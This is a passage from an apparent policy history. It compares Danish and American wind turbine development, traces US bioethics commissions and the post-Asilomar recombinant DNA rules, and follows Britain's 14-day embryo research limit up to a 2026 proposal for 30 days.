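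Many designers of the small American turbines came from aviation and tried to save weight. An airliner can be light and delicate because mechanics spend hours on it for every hour in the air, but a wind turbine has to run for months without attention. Danish manufacturers, who were used to selling machinery to farmers, built turbines that weighed about twice as much as most American ones for the same rotor area and lasted longer.

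Garud and Karnøe made this contrast famous in *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (2003). Bricolage means making do with what is at hand, and they use the word to describe how Danish builders, owners, testers and officials improved a modest machine through many small contributions. They suggest that the Americans may have failed "not despite, but because of their pursuit of a breakthrough".

The Danish state also funded large turbines, and gave that programme far more money than the one for small machines. Both programmes had the same wind, oil price and national tradition, which makes them useful to compare. The large Danish turbines ran better than most foreign ones, but there was no market for them in the 1980s, and the industry grew out of the small ones. The German wind developer Henning Holst sums this up as "NIVE, not Nibe". NIVE was the activists' group, and Nibe was the site of the first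 official turbines.

### The California boom

Danish manufacturers became a large industry because of American tax policy. In the early 1980s a federal tax credit covered 25% of the cost of a wind project and California covered another 25%. The state's regulators caught the electricity companies colluding to avoid renewable energy, fined them and ordered them to offer wind developers contracts at fixed prices. Sovacool and Sawin report that more than 95% of the world's new turbines between 1981 and 1985 went to California. A dollar bought nearly ten Danish kroner, which made Danish machines cheap in California.

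Danish firms supplied more than 4,600 of the nearly 11,000 turbines in California by the late 1980s. Many American designs failed in the mountain passes. Tax credits rewarded investment whether or not a turbine produced any electricity, and many investors never saw the machines they had paid for. But one American company, US Windpower, had more than 4,000 turbines running in California when it collapsed in 1996, and most were still in service in 2014. A company with no links to Danish folk schools could therefore build workable turbines, given enough capital and its own wind farms to learn from.

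The federal credit ended in 1985 and the market collapsed the next year. Most American manufacturers failed, and several Danish ones went bankrupt. Bonus survived because it had not overextended itself. The others reorganised and built larger, cheaper turbines, and exports rose from 500 million kroner in 1990 to 10 billion in 2000. Four of the world's six largest manufacturers were Danish before a round of consolidation in 2001. The German company Siemens took over Bonus a few years later.

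### What the two countries spent

Estimates of how much more the United States spent on research than Denmark vary widely. Sovacool and Sawin write that it spent twenty times as much between 1975 and 1988. Herman, citing Garud and Karnøe, gives $486 million against $53 million for 1974 to 1992, about nine times as much. Danish spending may have risen after 1988, but the estimates are so far apart that they probably also reflect different ways of counting.

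The American figures are more consistent. Garud and Karnøe say three quarters of the $486 million, or about $365 million, went to large turbines. Harvard Magazine reports that more than $380 million went to giant turbines from 1973 to 1988, and quotes the business historian Geoffrey Jones calling the result a "technological dead end".

Danish manufacturers had half the world market by 1985. In 1990 they supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. American-made turbines made up less than 18% of the capacity installed worldwide up to 2007, although the United States had spent more on wind research than any other country.

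The activists' design succeeded in Denmark with government support that was unusually generous for the country's size. On Herman's figures, Denmark spent about $10 per inhabitant on wind research, while the United States, with nearly fifty times as many people, spent about $2. Denmark also spent $150 million on market subsidies, or nearly $30 per inhabitant, against less than $4 in the United States.

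### Environmental groups and wind farms elsewhere

Denmark is a single case, and people study it because it succeeded. Three statistical studies compare many places, but they measure the environmental movement in general rather than self-builders.

*Tilting at windmills?* (Sine and Lee, 2009) examined attempts to start wind power businesses in the United States from 1978 to 1992. Entrepreneurs were more active where environmental groups had more members, partly because state regulation was friendlier to wind power there. Good wind also attracted more entrepreneurs in states where these groups had many members. Environmental groups and other social resources mattered more than natural resources such as land with good wind.

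Vasi (2009), in *Social Movements and Industry Development*, compared countries as well as regions. The wind industry grew fastest where there were many environmental groups and either good wind or a favourable political situation, so having many groups was not enough by itself.

*Gone with the Wind* (Carlos, Sine and colleagues, 2018) followed the American states from 1992 to 2007, using membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, to measure the movement's strength. States with more members gained more new wind farms. This advantage shrank as the number of existing wind farms grew, and once a state required electricity suppliers to buy some renewable power. In states with that requirement, windy land mattered more. The movement seems to have helped most while wind power was new and risky, before investors could expect a profit.

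Carlos and colleagues also counted 1,618 local protests against wind farms in newspaper reports. In their model, each additional protest in a state was associated with about 7% fewer new wind farms two years later. They consider the effect small, partly because a developer who gives up on one town can build in another in the same state. Massachusetts was an extreme case, with 186 protests in 2003, almost all against a single offshore project near Nantucket.

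None of these studies can fully rule out that places with strong environmental groups would have supported wind power anyway. Carlos and colleagues adjusted for income and several other differences, but Sierra Club membership and the number of existing wind farms were so closely correlated (0.84) that the researchers needed a statistical correction to separate their effects. The agreement between the studies makes a real effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

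### Would the turbines have come anyway?

High oil prices created the demand for wind power, but they affected every industrial country, so they cannot explain why the successful design came from Denmark. Natural wind resources cannot explain it either. In *Historical trajectories and corporate competences in wind energy*, Jones and Bouamane conclude that they did little to determine where the leading firms arose.

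The Gedser turbine is a stronger rival explanation, since it supplied the basic layout and the safety brake. But NASA's engineers had studied Gedser too, and still built two-bladed machines with the rotor behind the tower. The activists and small manufacturers took its lessons more seriously, perhaps because they had no aerospace industry. Gipe and Möllerström think that if Denmark had had one, its turbines would probably have failed like the others. If so, Denmark's industrial structure deserves some of the credit.

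Hendry and Harborne (2011) object to the emphasis on tinkerers. *(Wind) Power to the People* summarises their argument as saying that tinkerers mattered up to a point, after which progress required science and a lot of money. The later history supports them. Vestas began designing its own blades after storms broke some of Grove-Nielsen's in the winter of 1980–81. As machines grew, trial and error became too expensive, and manufacturers relied more on calculation and the test station's expertise.

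But the scientists and large firms mostly improved a machine that was already selling. The activists contributed in the early period that matters most in Arthur's model. *Path Dependence and New Technological Path Creation* (Simmie, 2012) uses the Danish case to argue that such models don't adequately account for people who set out to create a new path. Riisager, the Tvind builders and NIVE intended to change how Denmark made its electricity.

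Karnøe thinks Denmark could well have chosen nuclear power if its electricity companies had agreed on a type of reactor in the 1960s. Their indecision gave the campaign against nuclear power time to organise. That campaign aimed to refuse a technology, so the moderates were not solely responsible for the success of Danish wind turbines. The people who wanted to stop reactors were often the same people who wanted to build turbines, and each cause made the other more convincing.

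Without the activists, someone would probably still have built a reliable turbine. US Windpower came close, and MAN moved to three blades facing the wind after Growian failed. Concern about climate change would still have created a market in the 1990s. But the turbines would probably have arrived later, and Denmark would have been less likely to lead the industry. Danish wind power is still a much stronger example of steering than any of the appropriate technology movement's other projects, because the change reached the whole industry worldwide and has lasted more than forty years.

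### Large turbines and distant owners

Gipe and Möllerström find that turbines on land have converged on one layout, with three blades on the windward side of the tower, as on the Gedser turbine. Wind's share of Danish electricity rose from 2% in 1990 to 15% in 2000. Growth then stalled under a government sceptical of wind power, while the country's Economic Council concluded in a disputed analysis that wind had not been worth its cost. The prime minister changed course in 2008. By 2020 wind provided nearly 60% of the electricity Denmark generated and nearly 50% of what it consumed. The wind industry accounts for about 2.5% of private-sector jobs, according to the UNFCCC, the United Nations' climate change body.

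From the 1990s, owners replaced old turbines with fewer and larger ones, and the 1996 energy plan directed electricity companies to build more wind power, including offshore. Villagers who had bought a 55 kW turbine together could not finance an offshore wind farm, and local blacksmiths could not repair its turbines.

Danish wind power stayed locally owned for longer than it stayed small-scale. At one point about 150,000 Danish families owned a turbine or shares in one, and in 2005 individuals and co-operatives still owned 88% of wind farms. In the United States, communities owned about 2% of wind capacity in 2007. But the 88% figure seems to count a farmer's single turbine and a large offshore park as one wind farm each, so it probably understates the electricity companies' share of wind power at the time.

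Large companies thus changed wind power much as supermarkets had changed organic food. The shift has also led to political opposition. Karnøe notes that Danish groups now protest against new wind farms much as people once did against nuclear reactors, and that attitudes have changed where residents could buy a share.

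## 1974 to today: American bioethics commissions, human experiments and gene splicing

A bioethics commission can change research only if a government department, a court or a legislature acts on its reports, whereas Danish activists could build a turbine and show people that it worked. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) lists seven national commissions in the United States between 1974 and 2016. Most of the effects that anyone has traced came from the first two to issue reports.

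### How a report becomes a rule

Congress created the early commissions by law, and since the 1990s presidents have created them by executive order. The president or a cabinet secretary usually chooses the members, typically a dozen or so scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians. The members keep their jobs and meet in public every month or so, while a staff gathers evidence and drafts the reports.

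Commission members can hold hearings, order studies and ask agencies for information, but they cannot issue rules. The health secretary had to respond publicly to recommendations from the National Commission of 1974. Its successor, the President's Commission of 1980–83, could address recommendations to any federal agency, which then had 60 days to publish them for comment and another 180 days to announce whether it would act and why. Capron, who directed that commission's staff, considers this power "less than it seemed". Only Congress could act on a late reply, and no staff remained to follow up after the commission closed.

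An agency that agrees with a recommendation drafts a regulation, publishes the draft for comment and then issues a final version with the force of law. A recommendation can stall at any of these steps. After the National Commission reported on research in mental institutions, the health department proposed rules but never adopted them. In 1981 the President's Commission asked all federal agencies to follow a single set of rules for research on human subjects. The agencies agreed but took ten years to issue the rules, known as the Common Rule.

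### Tuskegee and the National Commission

Senator Walter Mondale held hearings in the late 1960s on whether the government needed a body to consider new biological technologies. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg opposed the idea, warning Congress that moralisers would obstruct medicine (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017, *What's the Use?*). James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, argued that decisions about these technologies were not purely technical and needed public discussion. The House of Representatives did not take up Mondale's proposal.

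That changed after a whistleblower revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The health department appointed its own panel to investigate, but Congress wanted a wider inquiry that would also report to Congress. The National Research Act of 1974 created the National Commission and required exactly five of its eleven members to be researchers who worked with human subjects.

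The fullest account of the commission's work is *Bioethics Commissions* (Gray 1995), by a sociologist who had served on its staff. The members elected their own chair, the Harvard obstetrician Kenneth Ryan. They soon asked their executive director to resign because he was also an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research they were examining. They met for two days a month and had dinner together on the first evening, which Gray thinks helped members with opposing views on abortion to cooperate.

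The commission's first task was to report on fetal research, which Congress had suspended until the report was delivered. Congress gave the members four months. They agreed on conditions under which the research could resume, and former members later counted the end of the suspension among the report's main effects.

Its best-known work is the Belmont Report of 1978, which gives three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means subjects must agree freely and know what they are agreeing to. Beneficence means researchers must limit harm and weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, and rules out using poor or captive people merely because they are easy to recruit.

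### What researchers had to do differently

Under the federal rules, a researcher who wants to test a drug on people must submit a plan to an institutional review board, a committee usually based at the researcher's own university or hospital. The board can demand changes or reject the plan. The researcher must also explain the study to each subject and obtain consent. These rules cover federally funded research and studies of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as drugs. Research on children must meet further conditions, including the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it.

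Most of this predated the commission. Since 1966, the Public Health Service had required committees to review the research it funded, and Congress wrote review boards into the 1974 act before the commission first met. The commission added a study of how the boards worked, principles for them to apply and detailed limits on research with vulnerable groups. Most boards have a majority of researchers, so researchers still largely judge each other's work.

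Prison research changed the most. American drug companies had tested many products on prisoners, but this largely ended after the commission's 1976 report. Half of the former members and staff Gray surveyed said the report had a critical effect on policy, though some of them thought the effect was bad. But companies paid for most of the prison trials, and the health department's rules did not bind them, so the bad publicity of those years may have mattered as much as the report.

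It is harder to say how much ordinary research improved, since nobody counted abuses before and after. An older case suggests that enforceable review matters. In 1946–48 American researchers in Guatemala deliberately exposed people to sexually transmitted diseases. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that the last presidential commission investigated and concluded that the researchers had violated medical ethics as they themselves understood it. They knew the principles well enough to restrict information about the work, but no outside committee had the power to stop them.

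Together, the scandal, the act and the commission set limits on human research that have lasted for half a century. They had much less influence on which diseases researchers study or which treatments companies develop.

### The pause in gene splicing

While Congress debated Tuskegee, molecular biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined other DNA to DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, and considered putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if such a bacterium escaped.

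In the July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Watson and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

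The pause lasted about seven months, until a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. The organisers limited attendance and invited mainly people who did such research, planned to, or had expertise in its hazards. The programme had five subjects, one of which was ethical and legal questions, but it did not include genetic changes to human beings or biological weapons.

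The participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if scientists took precautions in proportion to the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and special laboratories. Others were biological and changed the design of the technology itself. In unscheduled workshops over a few days, the participants who would have to use the new bacteria planned weakened strains that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

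The scientists had another motive besides safety. Berg later recalled that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

### Rules that soon loosened

NIH set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 and turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. Universities had to form local biosafety committees to approve experiments. The guidelines are not regulations, but *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that receives any federal money for recombinant DNA work must follow them for all such work, including projects it funds itself. A university could therefore lose grants if just one of its laboratories failed to follow them.

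Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research. None passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working. NIH then relaxed the guidelines, working closely with European molecular biologists. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the December 1978 revision shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. Over the next few years, NIH handed more decisions to the local committees and exempted whole classes of experiment.

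The rules were loosened after years of experiments had produced no sign of the feared epidemics, though critics could see this as scientists dismantling them once public attention had moved on. Loosening rules as evidence comes in fits Collingridge's advice better than most technology policy does, but the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments.

### *Splicing Life* and gene therapy

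By 1980 concern about gene splicing had shifted from escaped bacteria to genetically altered people. That year the main national organisations of American Protestants, Catholics and Jews wrote to President Carter about the "fundamental dangers" of human genetic engineering, and Carter's science adviser passed their letter to the President's Commission. Also in 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA, put genetically modified cells into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, well before most of his colleagues thought the method was ready.

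The commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, distinguished changes to a patient's ordinary body cells, which die with the patient, from changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, which descendants would inherit. It argued that the first kind was much like a bone-marrow transplant and nothing to fear in itself. It suggested that the NIH committee, whose original workload was shrinking, could review proposals to use altered genes to treat patients.

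Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, use the committee's minutes to trace what happened next. In 1984 NIH appointed a working group of fifteen, including Walters. Seven were laboratory scientists or clinicians, and the rest were ethicists, lawyers and policy experts. They wrote a list of questions that researchers would have to answer before trying gene therapy on a patient. On 1 April 1985 three members, including Capron, whose staff had worked on *Splicing Life*, spent their lunch break drafting a statement on germ-line (inherited) changes. After some editing, the committee announced that it would "not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations".

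That wording stayed in the guidelines for 34 years. It still had some influence in 2015, when the director of NIH cited it as one of three reasons for not funding gene editing in human embryos. But it was never a law and did not bind private researchers. It also restricted scientists little in 1985, when nobody had a safe way to make inherited changes. Walters and colleagues describe it as a way to create a "safe haven" for the treatment of patients, by assuring the public that the committee would consider nothing else.

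The committee reviewed its first proposal in 1989. Its public, case-by-case review then shrank in stages:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The FDA takes sole charge of approving trials, and the committee discusses only novel ones |
| 1999 | A patient dies in a gene therapy trial, and scrutiny increases for a time |
| 2016 | The committee reviews a trial only if it meets special criteria, as about 1% do |
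| 2019 | NIH ends the reviews and replaces the committee with a panel that gives general advice |

Finch and Gostin (2026) defend the narrowing in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Gostin chaired an Institute of Medicine committee that recommended it on the grounds that much of the research was no longer new and that other bodies already checked its safety.

### Was the science redirected?

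Molecular biology mostly developed as molecular biologists wanted. Companies used spliced genes to make insulin, researchers used them in almost every branch of biology, and gene therapy eventually reached patients. The pause delayed some experiments by months, and strict containment probably held up some work with tumour viruses for a few years. The weakened bacteria and local committees made the existing programme safer but didn't change its aims.

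Asilomar's effect depends mainly on what Congress would have done without it. If Congress had passed one of the bills, federal inspectors might have slowed the whole field, although some bills would mainly have extended NIH's rules to private companies. Congress faced a similar choice in the mid-1980s, when several of its leaders wanted a new agency for human genetics. Walters and colleagues say the NIH committee forestalled the agency by offering to review gene therapy. Capron likewise credits *Splicing Life* with protecting the field from "draconian regulations or statutes".

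If this account is right, moderates did affect where the technology went, by helping scientists work faster and more freely than Congress might have allowed, in return for precautions that most scientists could live with. People who wanted safe gene therapy got roughly what they asked for. The new review procedure did not answer the larger question the religious leaders had raised, which was whether anyone should have this power over human beings.

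### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

The United States tried another approach when it began to map all human genes. Watson, by then in charge of the project at NIH, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The programme, usually called ELSI, began in 1989 at NIH and the Department of Energy. NIH first gave it about 3% of its genome budget, and Congress later required at least 5%. The Department of Energy gave about 3%.

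The money paid for research grants, teaching materials and public events rather than a commission. Eric Juengst, who had run the NIH programme, called it an "un-commission". Scholars used the grants to study genetic privacy, what patients understand about genetic tests, and whether insurers or employers would penalise people for their genes. The programme continued after the project ended in 2003 and helped create an academic specialism.

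Critics usually complain that the programme could not affect policy. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, an encyclopedia article, reports Juengst's reply that national commissions also struggle to get policy advice across, and that good research gives policymakers a sounder basis for their decisions. In the article's own view, neither the basic science nor the "basic ethics research" did much to help people who had decisions to make.

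There is at least one partial exception. In 1995 an ELSI working group and a breast cancer group jointly proposed barring health insurers from using genetic information against people. A 1996 law gave limited protection, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act followed in 2008. Patient groups and scientists had lobbied for the act for years, so the programme deserves only part of the credit. The act governs how insurers and employers use genetic information, but it did not change the map, and no ELSI researcher had the authority to delay or redesign the sequencing.

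### How evaluators have judged the commissions

In 1993 Gray asked former members and staff of the first two commissions which reports had affected public policy, which had influenced bioethics and which were collecting dust. Twelve people answered for the National Commission and fourteen for the President's Commission. The table shows how many put each report in each category.

| Report | Critical effect on policy | Significant effect on bioethics | Collecting dust |
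|---|---|---|---|
| **National Commission (12 replies)** | | | |
| Research on the fetus | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Review boards | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Belmont Report | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Psychosurgery | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Study of future technologies | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **President's Commission (14 replies)** | | | |
| Definition of death | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| *Splicing Life* | 3 | 5 | 2 |
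| Compensation for injured subjects | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The respondents were judging their own work, and only five of the eighteen former President's Commission members who received the questionnaire returned it. But they called several of their own reports failures, and Gray's citation counts mostly match their judgments. The study of future technologies was Mondale's original idea. A contractor did most of it, and the commission wrote only the first ten pages of a thick volume. So this early attempt to look ahead was among the least influential things the National Commission did.

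Reports succeeded most often when an agency, court or legislature was already looking for an answer. Ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had died, so states needed a legal definition of death that took account of this. Most adopted the one the President's Commission proposed. The commission also chose, without a request from Congress, to report on life-sustaining treatment. That report dealt with when doctors may withdraw machines such as ventilators, a question the courts had been facing since the 1970s. By 1993, courts had cited it in 36 cases, including three in the Supreme Court. It probably changed the use of a medical technology more than *Splicing Life* did.

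Other evaluations disagree about how high a standard commissions should meet. In a 1993 review, the Office of Technology Assessment found that many of the President's Commission's reports had "sustained policy influence". In *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues cite the National Academies and a 2003 study of President Clinton's 1996–2001 commission by the research organisation RAND as evidence that commissions have influenced agency guidelines, professional policies and law. Wolf and colleagues were arguing for a new commission, and several of them had worked on earlier ones.

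Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, is stricter and credits only two reports with an "indisputably transformative" effect on policy, the Belmont Report and the one on the definition of death. Capron lists 49 publications by the commissions, which makes the success rate about 4%. Schwartz warns against relying on such counts, because commissions also influence which issues people regard as ethical ones. That influence has been narrow, since the commissions wrote mostly about human research and new biotechnologies, and very little about whether people could afford health care.

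Brian and Cook-Deegan, in the same collection from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, think many reports shouldn't be judged by whether they changed policy. A commission can educate the public, or give politicians time to think while tempers cool. Politicians can also benefit from publicly opposing it. In 1994 President Clinton rejected an NIH panel's most controversial recommendation on embryo research within hours, then adopted many of the others. These uses are real, but by this report's definitions most are closer to legitimation than to steering.

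American commissions are not unusually weak. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* found that 21 of 87 committees made no recommendations to their governments in 2017.

### Did commissions narrow the debate?

The sociologist John H. Evans made the most developed case against the commissions in *Playing God?* (2002). He studied the most influential writing on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the mid-1990s. In the early years, theologians and scientists argued about ends, such as whether people should try to design their descendants at all. Later writers mostly took a few ends for granted, such as patients' autonomy and avoiding harm, and argued about whether a given technique served them. Evans calls the first kind of debate "thick" and the second "thin".

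Evans explains this by who was making the decisions. Scientists feared that an aroused public would press Congress to restrict their work, so they preferred to deal with advisory commissions and agencies. Unelected officials could more easily defend a decision based on a short list of widely shared principles than a choice between rival views of human life. Professional bioethicists supplied such lists and gained influence, while theologians lost it. In his account, *Splicing Life* was a turning point because the commission turned a religious objection to "playing God" into questions about safety and consent.

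People who worked on the commissions have provided evidence for parts of this. Some of Gray's respondents thought the tone of *Splicing Life* too "soothing", and one said that people now recited the three Belmont principles like a "mantra". Kaebnick (2017) recalls in *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives* that the philosopher John Arras, who sat on the last commission, said such bodies find it hard to avoid "paint-by-numbers ethics". Berg's account of Asilomar also supports Evans's claim about what scientists feared.

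Defenders reply that a public body in a country of many faiths has to give reasons that people of different faiths can accept. Capron adds that agreement can come from real argument. Some members of the President's Commission at first believed that doctors must never withdraw life support. They changed their minds after reasoning from a principle that all the members shared, that patients may refuse treatment that does them no good by their own standards.

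President George W. Bush's council of 2001–09 provides a rough test. Its first chair, Leon Kass, wanted it to set out competing moral views in depth instead of seeking consensus, which is close to what Evans thought was missing. The council produced long, serious books, but the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the president had settled his policies on cloning and stem cells without waiting for its advice. Fossett and Meyer, in *Bioethics Panel*, were unimpressed by its 527-page volume on human dignity, a concept they considered too vague to guide policy. The council showed that a commission can hold a thick debate, but it had little effect on decisions, which fits Evans's view that officials have more use for thin arguments.

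Evans seems right about *Splicing Life* but less convincing about commissions in general. The rules on consent and prisoners were thin in his sense, but they still imposed limits that some leading scientists had fought. The commissions also didn't silence anyone. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin published a letter against inherited genetic changes, signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and a senator read it into the Congressional Record. Congress chose not to act on it. Commissions made that choice easier, but it is hard to show that a thicker debate would have produced a different law.

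### After the last commission

President Obama's commission held its final meeting in August 2016 and ceased to exist in 2017. Neither Donald Trump nor Joe Biden appointed another. In about 2022, Wolf and colleagues urged the Biden administration to appoint one, and suggested topics including the pandemic and artificial intelligence in medicine. France has had a permanent national ethics committee since 1983, and Capron suggests that the United States should have a permanent one too.

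More specialised panels filled part of the gap until the second Trump administration closed many of them. The health department's advisory committee on human research apparently no longer existed by April 2025, according to Bourque and Hesse (2025), in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*. The panel that replaced the recombinant DNA committee met for the last time that September. The NIH director praised its plan for involving communities in research, and the panel then disbanded, according to a STAT story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. By August 2026 the administration had ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The president still has a council on science and technology, but its stated purpose is to strengthen American leadership in those fields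 (The White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

The rules have outlasted the bodies that proposed them, much as the law on small power producers outlasted the appropriate technology offices. Researchers still need consent and a review board's approval, and laboratories still answer to biosafety committees. These local boards and committees judge one study at a time, and Finch and Gostin doubt that they have the capacity to address wider ethical questions. The FDA can rule on whether a gene therapy is safe and effective, but has no power to consider whether society should want it.

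## 1982 to today: limits on research with human embryos

In Britain, Parliament has decided how far society will let research on human embryos go. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, licensed scientists may experiment on embryos in the laboratory, but anyone who keeps one alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation commits a crime.

The issue arose from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. IVF often leaves a couple with more embryos than they need, and at the time nobody had settled whether scientists could use the spare ones for research.

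### Why day 14

In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes the two main positions at the time. Some people thought human life deserved full protection from fertilisation onwards, and not all of them had religious reasons. Others thought the benefits of research outweighed any claim an embryo might have, and would have allowed experiments for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It never published this evidence or explained how it had used it.

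The members declined to say when human life begins. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, they thought answers to such questions were "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". They asked instead how the law should treat embryos. A complete ban would have stopped the research needed to improve IVF, and unlimited research would have caused an uproar, so they looked for a cut-off point.

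The committee considered setting the limit at day 5, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, or day 11, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, suggested day 14. At about that time, the primitive streak, a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears and the embryo's cells begin to form three distinct layers. That is also the last point at which one embryo can split into twins or two can merge into one. Before then, nobody can say how many people an embryo might become, so McLaren thought this was the most plausible moment for an individual to begin.

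An American government board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, but *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* says the board linked it to the end of implantation, and that 14 days then seemed more than enough time for research. The limit was therefore a choice among several biologically reasonable stopping points.

Critics on both sides called the choice of 14 days arbitrary, since an embryo at 13 days hardly differs from one at 15. Supporters of research concluded that there should be no limit, and opponents concluded that research should be banned. Three members of the committee refused to endorse its recommendation. Cavaliere thinks the charge of arbitrariness misses the committee's purpose, which was to find a rule that people with incompatible views could accept.

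### The campaign in Parliament

The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the law in 1990. Many ordinary people at first condemned the research, and the sociologist Michael Mulkay writes in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) that Parliament came close to banning it. Scientists then organised a campaign that won over undecided politicians and many who had firmly opposed the research.

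*Fertile ground for debate* (1997), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, lists some of their advantages. Newspapers loved IVF babies, religious opinion was divided, and the government delayed a decision until the mood had changed. Scientists also had the authority to introduce a new word, "pre-embryo", for an embryo less than 14 days old. The word made it easier to support the research without seeming to approve of experiments on unborn children.

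By then all parties to the debate agreed that nobody should experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. They disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on younger embryos at all. Under the 14-day limit, researchers therefore gave up nothing they were asking for, while their opponents had to accept these experiments despite thinking them wrong.

### A limit nobody could reach

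For decades, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only about a week. The law professor Henry Greely writes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022) that this made the 14-day limit "a truly academic issue". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests that the limit may have been only a symbol, assuring the public that some things were off limits to scientists who could not do them anyway.

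British law allowed licensed scientists to grow embryos from day 7 to day 14, but nobody managed it until 2016. So for 26 of the 36 years since 1990, the limit stopped hardly anything that scientists were able to do. It may have discouraged laboratories from learning to grow embryos past day 14, but that can't explain why they took so long to grow them through the second week.

The law still had a large effect, because it permitted research that Parliament might have banned. Scientists used embryos to improve IVF and to develop embryonic stem cells. Like the gene-splicing rules after Asilomar, the compromise let a field continue by reassuring people who might have stopped it. It is clearer here what would have happened without the compromise, because Parliament seriously considered a ban that had wide support. By this report's definitions, the compromise was steering, in the direction most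 of the scientists wanted.

It also gave the public some influence over the rules. Beckett, Franklin and Rugg-Gunn (2025), in *Identifying enabling strategies for effective public dialogue in human embryo research*, argue that British opinion has shaped the legislation since Warnock. Every embryo research laboratory needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the 1990 law created. The opponents of unregulated research therefore obtained more than a time limit that researchers could not reach.

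### When laboratories came close

In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days. Both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. British law required the British team to stop. The American team faced no such law, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says it stopped out of respect for the international norm. This is good evidence that the 14-day limit was more than symbolic, although a laboratory that ignored it would also have risked its reputation.

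Several scientists and ethicists immediately called for a longer limit, as one would expect from Smajdor's argument. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities.

*Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) explains how the society's working group reached this advice after 14 months of discussion. Most of its eleven members wanted a longer limit. One of them, Azim Surani, had publicly called for one in 2016. The majority pointed to how little anyone knew about the weeks between day 14 and day 28, and to monkey embryos that had survived for 21 days in the laboratory. The arguments for waiting were that scientists had only just become able to study embryos in their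 second week, and that they should first show the public what the original compromise had achieved.

All the members eventually agreed to remove the ban, but they wanted each country to hold a public discussion before allowing longer experiments. Where the public and the law supported such experiments, a specialist committee could then consider proposals one at a time.

A commentary published by the Royal Society of Canada objected that if the public was to decide on the limit, the ISSCR should have kept the old one until it had, and people should have been able to argue for a shorter limit as well as a longer one. The commentary also warned that countries without rules of their own could become havens for the research.

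The change mattered most in countries like the United States, where the 14-day limit was only a norm. Scientific American reported that American review committees and private funders often rely on the ISSCR's guidelines because they are the only regularly updated set that represents scientists' views. In Britain and at least eleven other countries, the limit was law and stayed in force.

### The proposal for 30 days

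On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. The HFEA had already called for a review of the 14-day limit. Under the council's plan, scientists who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of their licence. Thirty days would let them study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council hopes such research will lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF.

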